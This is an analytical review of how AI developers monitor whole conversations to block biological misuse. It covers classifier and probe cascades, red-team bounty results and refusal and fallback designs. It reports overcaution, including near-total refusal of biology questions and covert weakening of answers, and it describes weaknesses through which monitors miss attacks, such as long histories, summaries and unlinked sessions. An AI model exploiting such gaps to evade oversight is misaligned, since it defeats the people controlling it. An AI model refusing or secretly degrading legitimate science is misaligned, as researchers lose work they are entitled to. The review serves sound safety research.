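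Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful help in 86.4% of 132 malicious scenarios without a monitor and in 9.9% with the TrajSafe monitor. Wrongful refusals on 146 harmless scenarios rose only from 8.9% to 11.6%. Existing guard models that also received the full conversation history did worse on both measures. The one that prevented the most harm allowed harmful help in 29.5% of the malicious scenarios and raised wrongful refusals to 55.5%.

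A safeguard that processes the whole conversation can therefore still refuse innocent users because of the topic. TrajSafe had an advantage in this comparison because it trained on scenarios from the same benchmark. On malicious scenarios adapted from another benchmark, the rate of harmful help fell from 73.1% to 15.4%, so much of the protection carried over. Guo and colleagues give no rate of wrongful refusals for that second test. They also found that the monitor slightly lowered Llama's score on a general knowledge exam, mainly in law and medicine. In one kind of error, which medical students would encounter often, it treated an exam question about a patient as a real consultation and advised seeing a specialist.

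*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a risk score that combines drift from the user's first stated purpose, the build-up of information and signs of changing compliance. The score runs alongside filters that check each turn. The paper treats drift as a weak signal that should never trigger action alone, which seems right because an ordinary research conversation can wander a long way from its first question.

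Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *BioShield*, apply the idea to biology. Their prototype computes

*R* = *αS* + *βH* + *λI*,

where *S* is the current message's harm score from 1 to 5, *H* combines the scores of recent messages, *I* is 1 if a language model judges the intent unsafe and 0 otherwise, and the Greek letters are weights. If *R* reaches a threshold, the system first tries to rewrite the message in safer, more general terms, and refuses if that fails. A second scanner checks the answer.

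In early tests of the scanner, 22.7% of attacks spread over several turns still succeeded. Das and colleagues call this a reduction but report neither the success rate without the scanner nor a false-positive rate. Their scoring scale is also somewhat concerning because routine vaccine work could score high before the system considers any context. The scale assigns 3 to questions about growing a disease agent and 5 to questions about changing its genes.

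### Keeping track of what the answers add up to

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, replace the risk score with an inventory. Experts first list the components that a harmful project would need. After each session, a language model reads only the assistant's outputs and marks which components they supplied. If *v*ⱼ is the list of marks for session *j*, the user's inventory is

*V* = *v*₁ OR *v*₂ OR … OR *v*ₙ,

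which means that a component counts once it has appeared in any session. The system flags the user when the inventory covers a set fraction of one project's list. Repeated answers and harmless sessions add nothing, so this design avoids the running sum's main fault.

In a test on 336 scenarios from outside biology, a detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of the harmful cases, while Magnet caught 75.0%. A third detector picked out the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history, judged those, and caught 72.0%. Most of the gain seems to come from looking beyond one session, with the inventory adding only a little.

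An inventory also can't detect a project that no expert has listed. It would have another problem in biology, where many components are dual-use and a graduate student would legitimately collect a lot of them. Isak and Dressman drew their harmless cases from general ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks, so their test provides little evidence of how the inventory would perform on a specialist's conversations.

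*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that comes closer to this difficulty. Its simulated users all asked about sensitive biology, but the harmless ones sent prompts derived from questions that leading models normally answer, while the harmful ones sent prompts derived from questions that those models refuse.

For each user, the monitor kept up to 30 of the most suspicious past prompts and judged them together. The team scored how well it separated the two groups, with 0.5 again meaning chance. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the score rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With a smaller guard model that the team had trained on similar prompts, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The stored prompts helped much more when the judge was better at interpreting them. Precision still fell as harmful prompts made up a smaller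 share of a user's history.

*BioGuard* (Tang, 2026) is a prototype that one independent researcher built for a hackathon in April 2026. It scores a biology conversation on how relevant it is to misuse, how much procedural knowledge it conveys and how much practical capability the user gains. It also records the reasons for each decision so that a reviewer can check them.

On a synthetic test set, BioGuard caught 28.9% of the harmful conversations and flagged no harmless ones. A keyword filter caught none. GPT-5.4, which Tang used as a filter without special training, caught all of them and flagged about 4.5% of the harmless ones. The project's main measure was recall with a false-positive rate of up to 5%, and GPT-5.4 did far better on it, although Tang presents BioGuard as the option that protects legitimate research. Versions of BioGuard that used only part of the conversation sometimes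 caught more than the full system. The prototype shows that auditable monitors of this kind are quick to build, but it offers no evidence that they outperform a strong general-purpose model.

### Students and scientists ask many questions too

Most people who ask a long series of related biology questions are students or scientists, so a monitor that treats persistence as suspicious will mainly flag them. Suppose one in 100,000 people who discuss pathogens with a chatbot intends harm. Suppose also that 90% of the people who intend harm ask twenty or more related questions, compared with 30% of everyone else. Among all who ask that many, only about 3 in 100,000 intend harm, which is three times the original rate but still very low.

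This is a strong case against counting questions but a weaker one against reading them, because their content can suggest either harmful or legitimate intent. A student's questions may follow a syllabus, and a vaccine researcher's may keep returning to safety checks. A monitor that recognizes such patterns can lower its estimate of risk as a conversation grows, which a running sum cannot do. TrajSafe's low rate of wrongful refusals suggests that some of this restraint can be learned through training.

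But when harmful users are this rare, even a good monitor will flag mostly innocent people, so blocking everyone it flags would be hard to defend. Asking users about their purpose is milder, though a dishonest user can give a false answer.

The published tests provide little evidence of how often a working biologist would be flagged. Pramod and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, and Tang all used simulated or synthetic conversations. Corll used 10,000 real conversations, but they came from the general public, whose questions seldom resemble a virologist's.

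## Classifiers that read the whole exchange

Anthropic and OpenAI can test their exchange classifiers on their own customers' traffic and pay people to attack the classifiers, which few academic groups can do. The resulting figures come from the companies themselves, and some look much better or worse depending on which older system they are compared with.

### Why separate checks failed

Anthropic's first system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. As *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains, the company trained both on synthetic data generated from a classifier constitution, a set of written rules for what to block and allow. Anthropic can therefore change what the classifiers block by rewriting the rules and generating new training data.

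The system was mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to give help that its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system cut the jailbreak success rate from 86%, for a model without classifiers, to 4.4%. The system also used 23.7% more computing and refused an extra 0.38% of queries. In a bounty programme, participants found one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a subject.

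Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe two weaknesses that further testing exposed. A prompt can contain a request that becomes clear only when the model puts its parts together, after the input classifier has already run. An answer can also be impossible to interpret without the question. "Two in the morning and one at night" is medical advice if the question was about tablets and a feeding schedule if it was about a cat. The output classifier received only the answer, so it had to give both the same score. A stricter threshold on either classifier would not have given it the other half of the exchange.

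Attacks of this kind tend to make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two on Claude Opus 4, and its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. They don't find this very reassuring, because the difference between the two scores suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces capability less.

### Adding the answer to the question

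Before the model answers, the exchange classifier scores the prompt. As the model writes, the classifier scores the answer in batches of tokens (words or parts of words), using the preceding conversation as context for each batch. The system saves its computations on the earlier text so that it doesn't repeat them for every batch. If a score passes the threshold, the system stops the answer.

Anthropic built this classifier by giving the answer as well as the question to its existing input classifier, a specially trained version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5. The new version used about 50% more computing power than the old pair of classifiers, because the old output classifier was a smaller model.

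An exchange classifier can allow a textbook answer to a dual-use biology question and still block laboratory detail, whereas an input classifier must classify the question before the model answers.

### Screening all traffic with a linear probe

Running a separate language model on every exchange is expensive, so Anthropic put a linear probe in front of it. The probe works on the activations of the model that is answering the user, which are numbers the model has to compute anyway. At each token *t*, the probe takes the activations *ψ*ₜ from all the model's layers, multiplies them by learned weights *W* and adds a constant *b*:

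*z*ₜ = *W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*.

A standard function then turns the score *z*ₜ into a probability of harm. A score of 0 means 50%, and higher scores mean harm is more likely. In the paper's worked example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The probe is hard to train because each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token before the rest of the answer exists. If two exchanges open with the same harmless explanation of how vaccines work and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would label the shared opening as harmful in one and harmless in the other. This would push the probe's score towards 50% on harmless text.

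Anthropic's solution is to make some tokens count more than others in training. It first averages the scores of the latest 16 tokens, which gives a smoothed score *s*ₜ. It then gives each token the weight

*w*ₜ = exp(*s*ₜ / *τ*) / Σ exp(*s*ᵤ / *τ*),

where the sum runs over all the scored tokens *u* in the exchange and *τ* sets how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. A low score on the innocent opening then costs the probe almost nothing, even if the exchange later turns harmful. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange costs it a lot. The averaging means that one alarming word, such as "toxin", shouldn't be enough to flag an exchange without support from the words around it.

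Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, fewer than a small language-model classifier and almost as few as one built on Claude Haiku 4.5. But it also flagged more harmless scientific requests than those classifiers did. That result matters most to biologists, yet the paper gives no figure for it.

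Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can't easily manipulate a model's internal activations. The test doesn't establish this, because it used a fixed set of attacks, none of them adapted to the probe. The probes in *The Illusion of Intent* also did worse than chance once the most telling words were removed, which shows that a classifier can read activations and still depend on vocabulary.

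### What a cascade saves and what it loses

As an illustration, suppose that a cascade's first stage costs 1% as much as running the model itself and its second stage 50%, with 5% of traffic going on to the second. The total is

0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.035,

or 3.5% of the cost of running the model. Using the second stage on everything would cost 50%.

The saving has a price in missed cases. If the first stage catches 95% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 90% of the ones it receives, together they catch

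0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855,

or 85.5%, since the second stage can't recover what the first let through.

A developer can reduce this loss by having the first stage flag more exchanges. If it caught 99% of harmful exchanges and passed on 10% of all traffic, the cascade would catch 89.1% and cost 6%. Users wouldn't necessarily notice the extra flags, since a flag at this stage only triggers another check. If the first stage flags 5% of legitimate exchanges and the second wrongly blocks 1% of those, the system refuses 0.05% of legitimate exchanges.

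Anthropic's first cascade put a smaller language model in front of the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The smaller model cost about a third as much to run and passed on about 10% of traffic. Because it ran on everything, it accounted for 77% of the system's total cost, so replacing it with a probe removed most of the remaining expense.

In the final system, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, and the system refuses 0.05%, or about one in 110 escalated exchanges.

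### How the probe and the classifier vote

A simple cascade would let the Haiku classifier decide every escalated case alone. Anthropic combines its score with the probe's:

*z*_final = 0.55 × *z*_probe + 0.45 × *z*_classifier.

Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier helps because they make different mistakes. When Cunningham and colleagues ranked attack attempts by score, the probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less than two language-model classifiers did. The combined score let fewer attacks through than either score alone. On the same data, a cascade that started with a probe beat the Haiku classifier at about a hundredth of its cost. The team chose the weights for these comparisons using the test set, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights did almost as well.

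The formula also allows a high probe score to outweigh a low classifier score. For example, a vaccine researcher's exchange might get +2 from the probe because of its vocabulary and −2 from the classifier (a 12% probability of harm). The combined score is 1.10 − 0.90 = 0.20, so a system with a threshold of 0 would block the exchange. With −3 from the classifier, the score would be −0.25 and the researcher would get an answer. These numbers are invented, and Anthropic doesn't publish its threshold. If the probe scores science in general too high, as the paper suggests, the combined score can still be too high after the classifier's check.

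### Paying people to break the system

Anthropic recruited red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and offered maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Each had to find one method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each question, language models listed points from the answers of a model without safeguards, then checked how many of those points appeared in the answer the red-teamer obtained. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's. A method that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

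| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
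| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had less than half the old pair's rate of vulnerabilities, but the counts are tiny. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about one time in five by chance. The evidence that the final system is more robust than the plain exchange classifier is even weaker, because the final system had one vulnerability and would have had about two at the plain classifier's rate.

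Pooling the three newer systems gives a better comparison. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, or about 0.008 per thousand, which is still less than half the old rate. This makes it fairly likely that judging the exchange as a whole helped, but doesn't prove it, because the newer systems guarded a different Claude model from the old pair. For both cascades, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave the red-teamers sample questions to practise on.

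Universal jailbreaks also became harder to find. Red-teamers found four methods that got answers to all eight questions from a model protected by the old pair, after an average of 27 hours' work by their own estimates. They found one that worked against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found one that worked against either cascade, including the final system, which faced an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts.

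However, according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade without a probe, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. Similar efforts could also end the final system's clean record. Cunningham and colleagues also found that ordinary software bugs could let attackers bypass the safeguards, however good the classifier was.

### Forty times cheaper than what?

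Anthropic's headline 40-fold reduction in computation is relative to the single exchange classifier, the most computationally intensive design in the table. The reduction is about 29-fold relative to the old pair and about 8-fold relative to the cascade without a probe. The first cascade used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier, but an updated classifier and more efficient software would have produced a threefold reduction without a cascade.

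These figures all compare safeguards with each other. Anthropic says the final system costs about 1% as much as running Claude Opus 4.0 itself. The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the old safeguards' cost, and it matches the 3.5% in the cascade illustration only by coincidence.

The choice of baseline matters even more for refusals. Anthropic describes the final rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop, which is correct against the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the old design, it refused 0.073% of production traffic. The drop from that figure is a little under a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than either of the two designs in between.

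Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, where the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the results. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, which would include any correct refusals.

Like Anthropic's session average for Fable 5, this rate doesn't show how often biologists are affected. If 1% of queries concerned biology and the system refused only those queries, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean it refused 5% of biology queries.

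### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first stage checks for the topic instead of signs of harm. Its 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 describe the basic design. According to the more recent *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a fast classifier first decides whether the content concerns one of two protected areas, biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. The two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, use both an updated version of the older kind of topic classifier and topic classifiers that work on activations. A flag from any of them is enough to escalate.

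The second stage is a safety reasoner, a language model that OpenAI trained to apply a written policy. It identifies which category in OpenAI's list of threats the model's response belongs to, if any, and blocks the response if it counts as high-risk under the policy. For ordinary users, the blocked responses include some dual-use help, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus.

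OpenAI describes the reasoner as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model. In LatchBio's test, gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning on hazardous tasks usually mentioned dual use but then interpreted the task as harmless. OpenAI trained its own reasoner specifically for this work, so it may not share this weakness, but LatchBio's result is a reason for outside testing.

A first stage that checks for the topic should miss fewer cases, because it's easier to recognise that a conversation is about biology than that it's dangerous. It also sends nearly everything a biologist writes to the reasoner. This doesn't block anyone by itself, but it takes more computing power and exposes biologists to the reasoner's mistakes far more often than it does people who ask about recipes.

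In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the whole system caught 94.8% of the harmful biology cases in a test set. Recall was 87.7% for prompts and 89.7% for the model's responses. For cybersecurity, overall recall was lower, at 80.6%. The test set combined difficult cases from real traffic, conversations from OpenAI's own investigations and synthetic examples. Experts in biology and cybersecurity checked it.

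The overall figure is higher than both the prompt and response figures, so it can't be their average. It presumably counts a conversation as caught if the system flags either part. In that case, independent errors would leave about 1.3% of harmful conversations uncaught (12.3% × 10.3%). The actual share is 5.2%, four times as high, so the monitor seems more likely to miss a harmful response when it has also missed the prompt. Recall doesn't measure false positives, and OpenAI doesn't report a false-positive rate beside it.

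OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra keeps the two-stage monitor, with a reasoner that performs comparably to GPT-5.5's. The card also cites an outside test by SecureBio, in which GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, while Astra refused 82.9%. The safeguards also wrongly refused more harmless requests, 4.7% for Astra compared with 1% for Sol.

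SecureBio's 66.2% for Sol is far below OpenAI's 94.8%. The two tests used different questions and probably different standards for what should be refused, since OpenAI measures its monitor against its own policy. A monitor can enforce a policy reliably and still allow things that an outside biosecurity group would want refused.

Testers have beaten the same basic monitor in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6, often within hours. It had help that real attackers wouldn't get, including the exact wording of the policy and the reasoner's written reasoning. OpenAI worked to block the specific methods the Institute reported, but the Institute expects more testing to turn up similar ones. The finding shows that a reasoning model in the second stage doesn't guarantee robustness, though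 it doesn't show how easily the biology safeguards would fail.

### When the history is too long

Every classifier has a limit on how much text it can process at once, and text beyond that limit has no effect on its score. The size of the resulting loss is unknown. For the probe tests, Cunningham and colleagues cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, roughly 15,000 words, so the results don't cover longer conversations. A researcher who spends a day working through data with an agent could easily exceed that length.

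The probe has another possible weakness in long conversations. In use, it replaces the 16-token average with a running one,

*r*ₜ = *λr*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *λ*)*z*ₜ,

where *λ* is a number between 0 and 1. Each old score shrinks by a factor of *λ* with every new token. With *λ* = 0.9, for example, a score from 50 tokens ago keeps only about 0.5% of its original weight. This doesn't mean that the probe forgets the conversation, because the model's current activations can still carry information from much earlier text. Nobody has published a measurement of how much of that information the probe uses after several hours of work.

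When the history of an agent session becomes too long, the software around the model often replaces older messages with a short summary. A summary such as "analysed the protein data and improved the design" could describe work on a laundry enzyme or on something dangerous. A classifier that received only the summary would lack the context it needed, like the filters that judged a request without its attached file. A developer could store the full record and check it separately, but this would cost more and leave more private data to protect. The risk from summaries is inferred from how the software works, and the tests of Anthropic's classifiers didn't examine it.

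### Work that happens outside the chat

An agent asked to make a laundry enzyme more stable in hot water might download a protein sequence, write a script, run a prediction program, inspect a table of numbers and change the sequence. The user's only messages could be the original request and "continue". Nearly all the evidence about what the agent is doing would be in files and program output.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) concludes that developers should monitor agents differently from chatbots. Relevant signals may be spread over tool calls, code, data access and the way an agent combines steps, and a single prompt and answer may contain none of them. The brief mainly covers biological tools, which are specialised programs that can, for instance, predict the effects of a genetic change. An agent that chooses and runs these programs can reduce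 the expertise a user needs, even if it contributes no new science.

The Forum based the brief on consultations with experts and didn't measure how much a chat-style classifier would miss, but it cites experiments on related questions. In one RAND assessment, agents could already carry out initial tasks in choosing and operating biological tools. Another RAND study tested safeguards built into the tools. The Forum takes the results as a sign that such safeguards are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore, bypass or disable them. The Forum suggests coordinating safeguards across the model, the software that runs the agent and the tools, with extra authorisation, logging and human review for the riskiest work.

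The Forum's argument also fits the results of Wintermute and colleagues' benchmark, in which the filters often missed hazards present only in the attached data. Passing every file and tool result to a classifier would address part of the problem. But LatchBio's guards received the data files and still performed poorly, so the classifier would also need enough biological knowledge to interpret the files.

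Separate conversations cause a similar loss. An exchange classifier that starts over with each conversation can't combine what a user obtained on Monday with what they obtained on Thursday. Isak and Dressman's test showed that tracking users across sessions can recover much of this loss, but the test didn't cover biology, and no comparable figure exists for the biology classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI run.

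Providers can't always tell which requests belong to the same conversation. OpenAI says that some requests from software developers arrive without a lasting conversation identifier, so its monitor for misbehaving agents can't join them into one history or pause the conversation automatically. Any biology monitor that relied on earlier requests would have the same problem. Checks on the whole account can recover some of the context that an exchange classifier loses, if the user keeps to one account.

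### Checking an answer while the user reads it

Chatbots usually display an answer as the model writes it. A classifier that waits for more text can make a better decision, but by then the user may have read the harmful part. A classifier that acts early has less evidence, so it will stop more harmless answers.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced classifiers that monitor the activations of Sol and Terra during generation. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the display while a separate check examines the text. If the check confirms the harm, the system blocks the rest, and otherwise the answer resumes. A false alarm from the activation classifiers therefore delays the answer instead of blocking it. Biologists would probably see more of these pauses than other users if OpenAI's classifiers flag harmless science as readily as Anthropic's probe does, but this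 is a guess because it applies one company's result to another's system.

The timing also affects how to interpret Anthropic's probe results. Cunningham and colleagues graded the harm in the model's complete answer but counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point. An answer with its useful content in the first paragraph would therefore count as blocked even if the classifier flagged it only in the last. They acknowledge that this method may underestimate how often attacks succeed. They do not report how much text users would have seen before a block or how long the checks delay an answer, although Anthropic could measure both.

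### When earlier biology makes a harmless question look worse

Context can also lead a classifier to flag harmless requests from innocent users. An epidemiology student might spend an hour asking how influenza spreads through a school, then paste in a slow spreadsheet formula and ask, "How can I make this more efficient?" A classifier that reads the whole conversation might connect "more efficient" with the virus, even though the question is about the spreadsheet.

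Anthropic's training method addresses a different case, in which a harmless opening comes before harmful content. It trains the probe not to flag the exchange too early, but it doesn't ensure that a neutral question gets a neutral score after a long discussion of disease.

It is unknown whether this happens often. The probe flagged harmless science at a higher rate, and Astra refused 4.7% of harmless requests in SecureBio's test, so legitimate biology can trigger safeguards, but neither test varied the earlier conversation. A direct test would put the same final question after an hour of virology and after an hour of cooking, then compare how often the classifier flags it. The test should include questions that earlier biology makes safer, such as a vaccine maker's question about leftover live virus, because a classifier that gave less weight to the history would also lose the benefit of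 that context.

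## Where the boundary is drawn and what happens at it

Someone has to decide which biology a classifier should block, however much of the conversation it receives. "Dangerous biology" is too vague, because two experts could easily disagree about whether it includes a question on how influenza enters a cell. A classifier trained on their conflicting labels would learn little about how to treat such questions.

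### From written rules to training data

Developers settle these disagreements with a written policy, such as Anthropic's classifier constitution. A language model writes many example exchanges for each rule, and each exchange takes its label from the rule. For a rule that allows questions about how medicines work, the model might write a nurse's question about blood thinners and a student's question about captopril, both labelled as allowed. The developer then trains the classifier on the examples.

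Gaps in the rules can cause classifier errors. If the rules forbid help with making toxins but never mention antivenoms, most of the training examples that contain "toxin" may be harmful, and the classifier may learn to flag the word itself. Detailed exceptions prevent this by adding harmless examples that closely resemble the forbidden ones.

Even with good rules, developers usually block somewhat more than the policy requires. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) calls the extra part a safety margin, meaning very likely benign content that the classifier blocks out of caution. Apart from this margin, the company wants the classifier to block both clearly harmful and dual-use requests.

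A simple model shows what the margin achieves. Suppose each request has a true risk *h*, and the developer wants to block everything at or above a line *L*. The classifier estimates *h* with normally distributed errors of standard deviation *σ*, and it blocks whenever its estimate reaches *L* − *m*, where *m* is the margin. The chance that it misses a request lying exactly on the line is

*P*(miss) = Φ(−*m*/*σ*),

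where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With no margin, the classifier misses half of these requests. With *m* = *σ* it misses 16%, and with *m* = 2*σ* only 2.3%. In return, it blocks most of the harmless requests whose risk lies between *L* − *m* and *L*.

If better training halves *σ*, the developer can halve the margin and still miss only 2.3%. Halving the margin without improving the classifier would raise the miss rate on the line to 16%. Users would see fewer blocks in both cases, so a fall in blocks doesn't show whether the classifier improved.

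### Responses between answering and refusing

A flagged request doesn't have to end in a refusal. Developers can choose among several responses, and each has different costs.

| Response | Cost to a legitimate user | Cost to a misuser |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | None | None |
| General answer without operational detail | Small for a student, large for someone working in a laboratory | Has to find the practical detail elsewhere |
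| Warning added to the answer | A little extra reading | Almost none |
| Redaction of part of the answer | Gaps, which may make the rest misleading | Loses the parts removed |
| Refusal | Loses the whole answer, including the harmless parts | Loses the whole answer |
| Fallback to a weaker model | A less capable answer | Gets only the weaker model's help |

Falling back to a weaker model makes sense if the danger comes from what the strongest model adds. The weaker model can answer most homework questions about as well, while giving someone who intends harm less help that they couldn't get elsewhere. This works only if the weaker model is safe enough to answer. Claude Opus 5, which now handles many of Fable 5's flagged requests, has its own safety classifiers.

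It also matters whether users know about the switch. Fortune (2026) reports that Fable 5 openly redirected biology requests at launch but quietly weakened its answers to some requests about building advanced AI. Researchers and developers objected because a user could get a deliberately poor answer without knowing it. Hidden weakening would be especially risky in medicine, where a doctor might rely on the answer. But it would also give people trying to misuse the model less information about what the system blocks, which is presumably why a developer would choose it.

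When the classifier is triggered, Anthropic's own apps automatically switch to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developers who use the model through its API (the interface that lets other programs call it) get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. The refusal can come before any text or partway through an answer. With automatic fallback on, later messages in the same conversation usually go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. An epidemiologist whose virology question triggers the classifier may therefore still get the weaker model when asking for help with a spreadsheet later in that conversation.

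Anthropic also charges API customers for biology refusals that arrive before any output, to deter large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It does this only in categories where it measures few false positives.

### Testing graded responses

In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) tested controllers, which are programs that sit between the model and the user and choose one of four actions. "Allow" leaves the draft answer as it is. "Warn", despite its name, removes numbered steps and exact numbers, and "redact" removes more of the procedure. "Refuse" replaces the draft with general background and safety principles.

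Three of the controllers follow fixed rules about wording and form. One scores only the user's prompt, another scores only the model's output, and the third combines the two scores. The other two are language-model moderators, which receive both the request and the draft and then pick an action. Mahato ran the controllers on answers from two Claude models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini.

The table shows how often the system intervened on 181 legitimate biology questions. It also shows selectivity, which is the intervention rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign prompts in 47 matched sets.

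| Design | Legitimate questions affected | Selectivity (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | 16.3% | +24.5 |
| Output-only | 97.7% | −8.0 |
| Prompt and output combined | 72.0% | −5.3 |
| Claude moderator | 44.3% | +32.4 |
| Gemini moderator | 16.5% | +31.0 |

The output-only design interfered with almost every legitimate question and intervened more often on benign prompts than on dual-use ones, probably because good teaching answers in biology also contain steps and numbers. Exchange classifiers benefit from reading the answer because they are trained to judge its content, whereas this controller scored only surface features.

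The prompt-only design did very little, although its results look much better. The figures include refusals by the model's provider. Mahato used half of the legitimate questions for calibration, and the providers of the two Claude models had already refused about a third of that half. The prompt-only controller affected none of the held-out questions to Gemini and o4-mini. Nearly all of its 16.3% and most of its selectivity therefore seem to come from the Claude refusals.

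Mahato then looked for settings that would affect at most 20% of legitimate questions. No controller could meet that limit on the Claude models, because the providers' refusals alone exceeded it. On Gemini, the Claude moderator affected 3.3% of held-out legitimate questions. Its selectivity was 59.6 points, compared with 6.4 for the prompt-only rules, which is the best evidence in the paper for using a model as the judge. The same moderator reached only 27.7 points on o4-mini, but a different statistical correction would have raised that to 57.4, so the figures aren't very stable.

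A further study, with its rules fixed in advance, was less encouraging. Two of six configurations passed, but both did so because of the same refusals by Claude Opus's provider. On 104 new pairs of prompts, selectivity remained positive, but the system intervened on more than 20% of the benign prompts. No automated checker was reliable enough to confirm that an edited answer had lost its harmful content. Mahato therefore doesn't claim that any of the designs reduced biological risk.

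For an earlier version of the paper, Mahato had people rate the answers from 0 to 4, then rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and no controller, answers to harmless questions scored 0.981 for correctness, and answers to harmful questions scored 0.183 for how usable their content was. A controller that could only refuse cut the usability score to 0.075, but correctness fell to 0.579. The controller with all four actions cut the usability score to 0.109 and kept correctness at 0.944.

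Simply instructing Claude to be careful did better than either, with scores of 0.964 and 0.015. On Gemini, the instruction lowered the harmful score only from 0.336 to 0.286, while the full controller lowered it to 0.161. The ratings cover only six harmless and six harmful tasks, each in several versions, so they are weak evidence about biology in general. But they suggest that graded responses can preserve much of the usefulness that a refusal would lose, and that the best method depends on the underlying model.

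### Fable 5 launches with most biology blocked

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it relied on fallback, sending most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic's earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons.

At launch, Anthropic said it was no longer sure the narrow block was enough. It worried that well-resourced groups would seek help with very risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, had outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Anthropic warned that the same skill could be misused. It accepted overly broad safeguards so that it could release the model quickly.

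Scientists soon complained. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code switched to the fallback on his first turn, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that other users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

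*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the evaluation company Vals AI found refusal rates of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused ones and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Anthropic had promised to tell users about every fallback, but Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event instead of in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

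### The August update

On 7 August, after several weeks of work, Anthropic announced a narrower classifier. The company had rewritten the constitution to describe benign uses in detail, with comments from internal and external experts, then produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, the change cut biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products.

The people who benefited most were healthcare professionals and those with everyday questions about symptoms, lab results or coursework. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It now offers vetted users in those fields more permissive access through its Life Sciences Verification Program.

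The 85% reduction applies only to biology fallbacks. Other subjects, including cybersecurity, also trigger fallbacks in Fable 5, so the reduction in total fallbacks must be smaller and must vary with what people use each product for. If nothing else changed, total fallbacks would fall by 34% on a product where biology caused 40% of them, and by 8.5% on a programming tool where biology caused 10%.

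The average can also hide large differences between users. Suppose that of 100 biology fallbacks, 80 come from everyday questions and 20 from professional research. If an update removes all 80 everyday fallbacks and five of the professional ones, total biology fallbacks fall by 85%, but researchers still face three-quarters of the fallbacks they had before.

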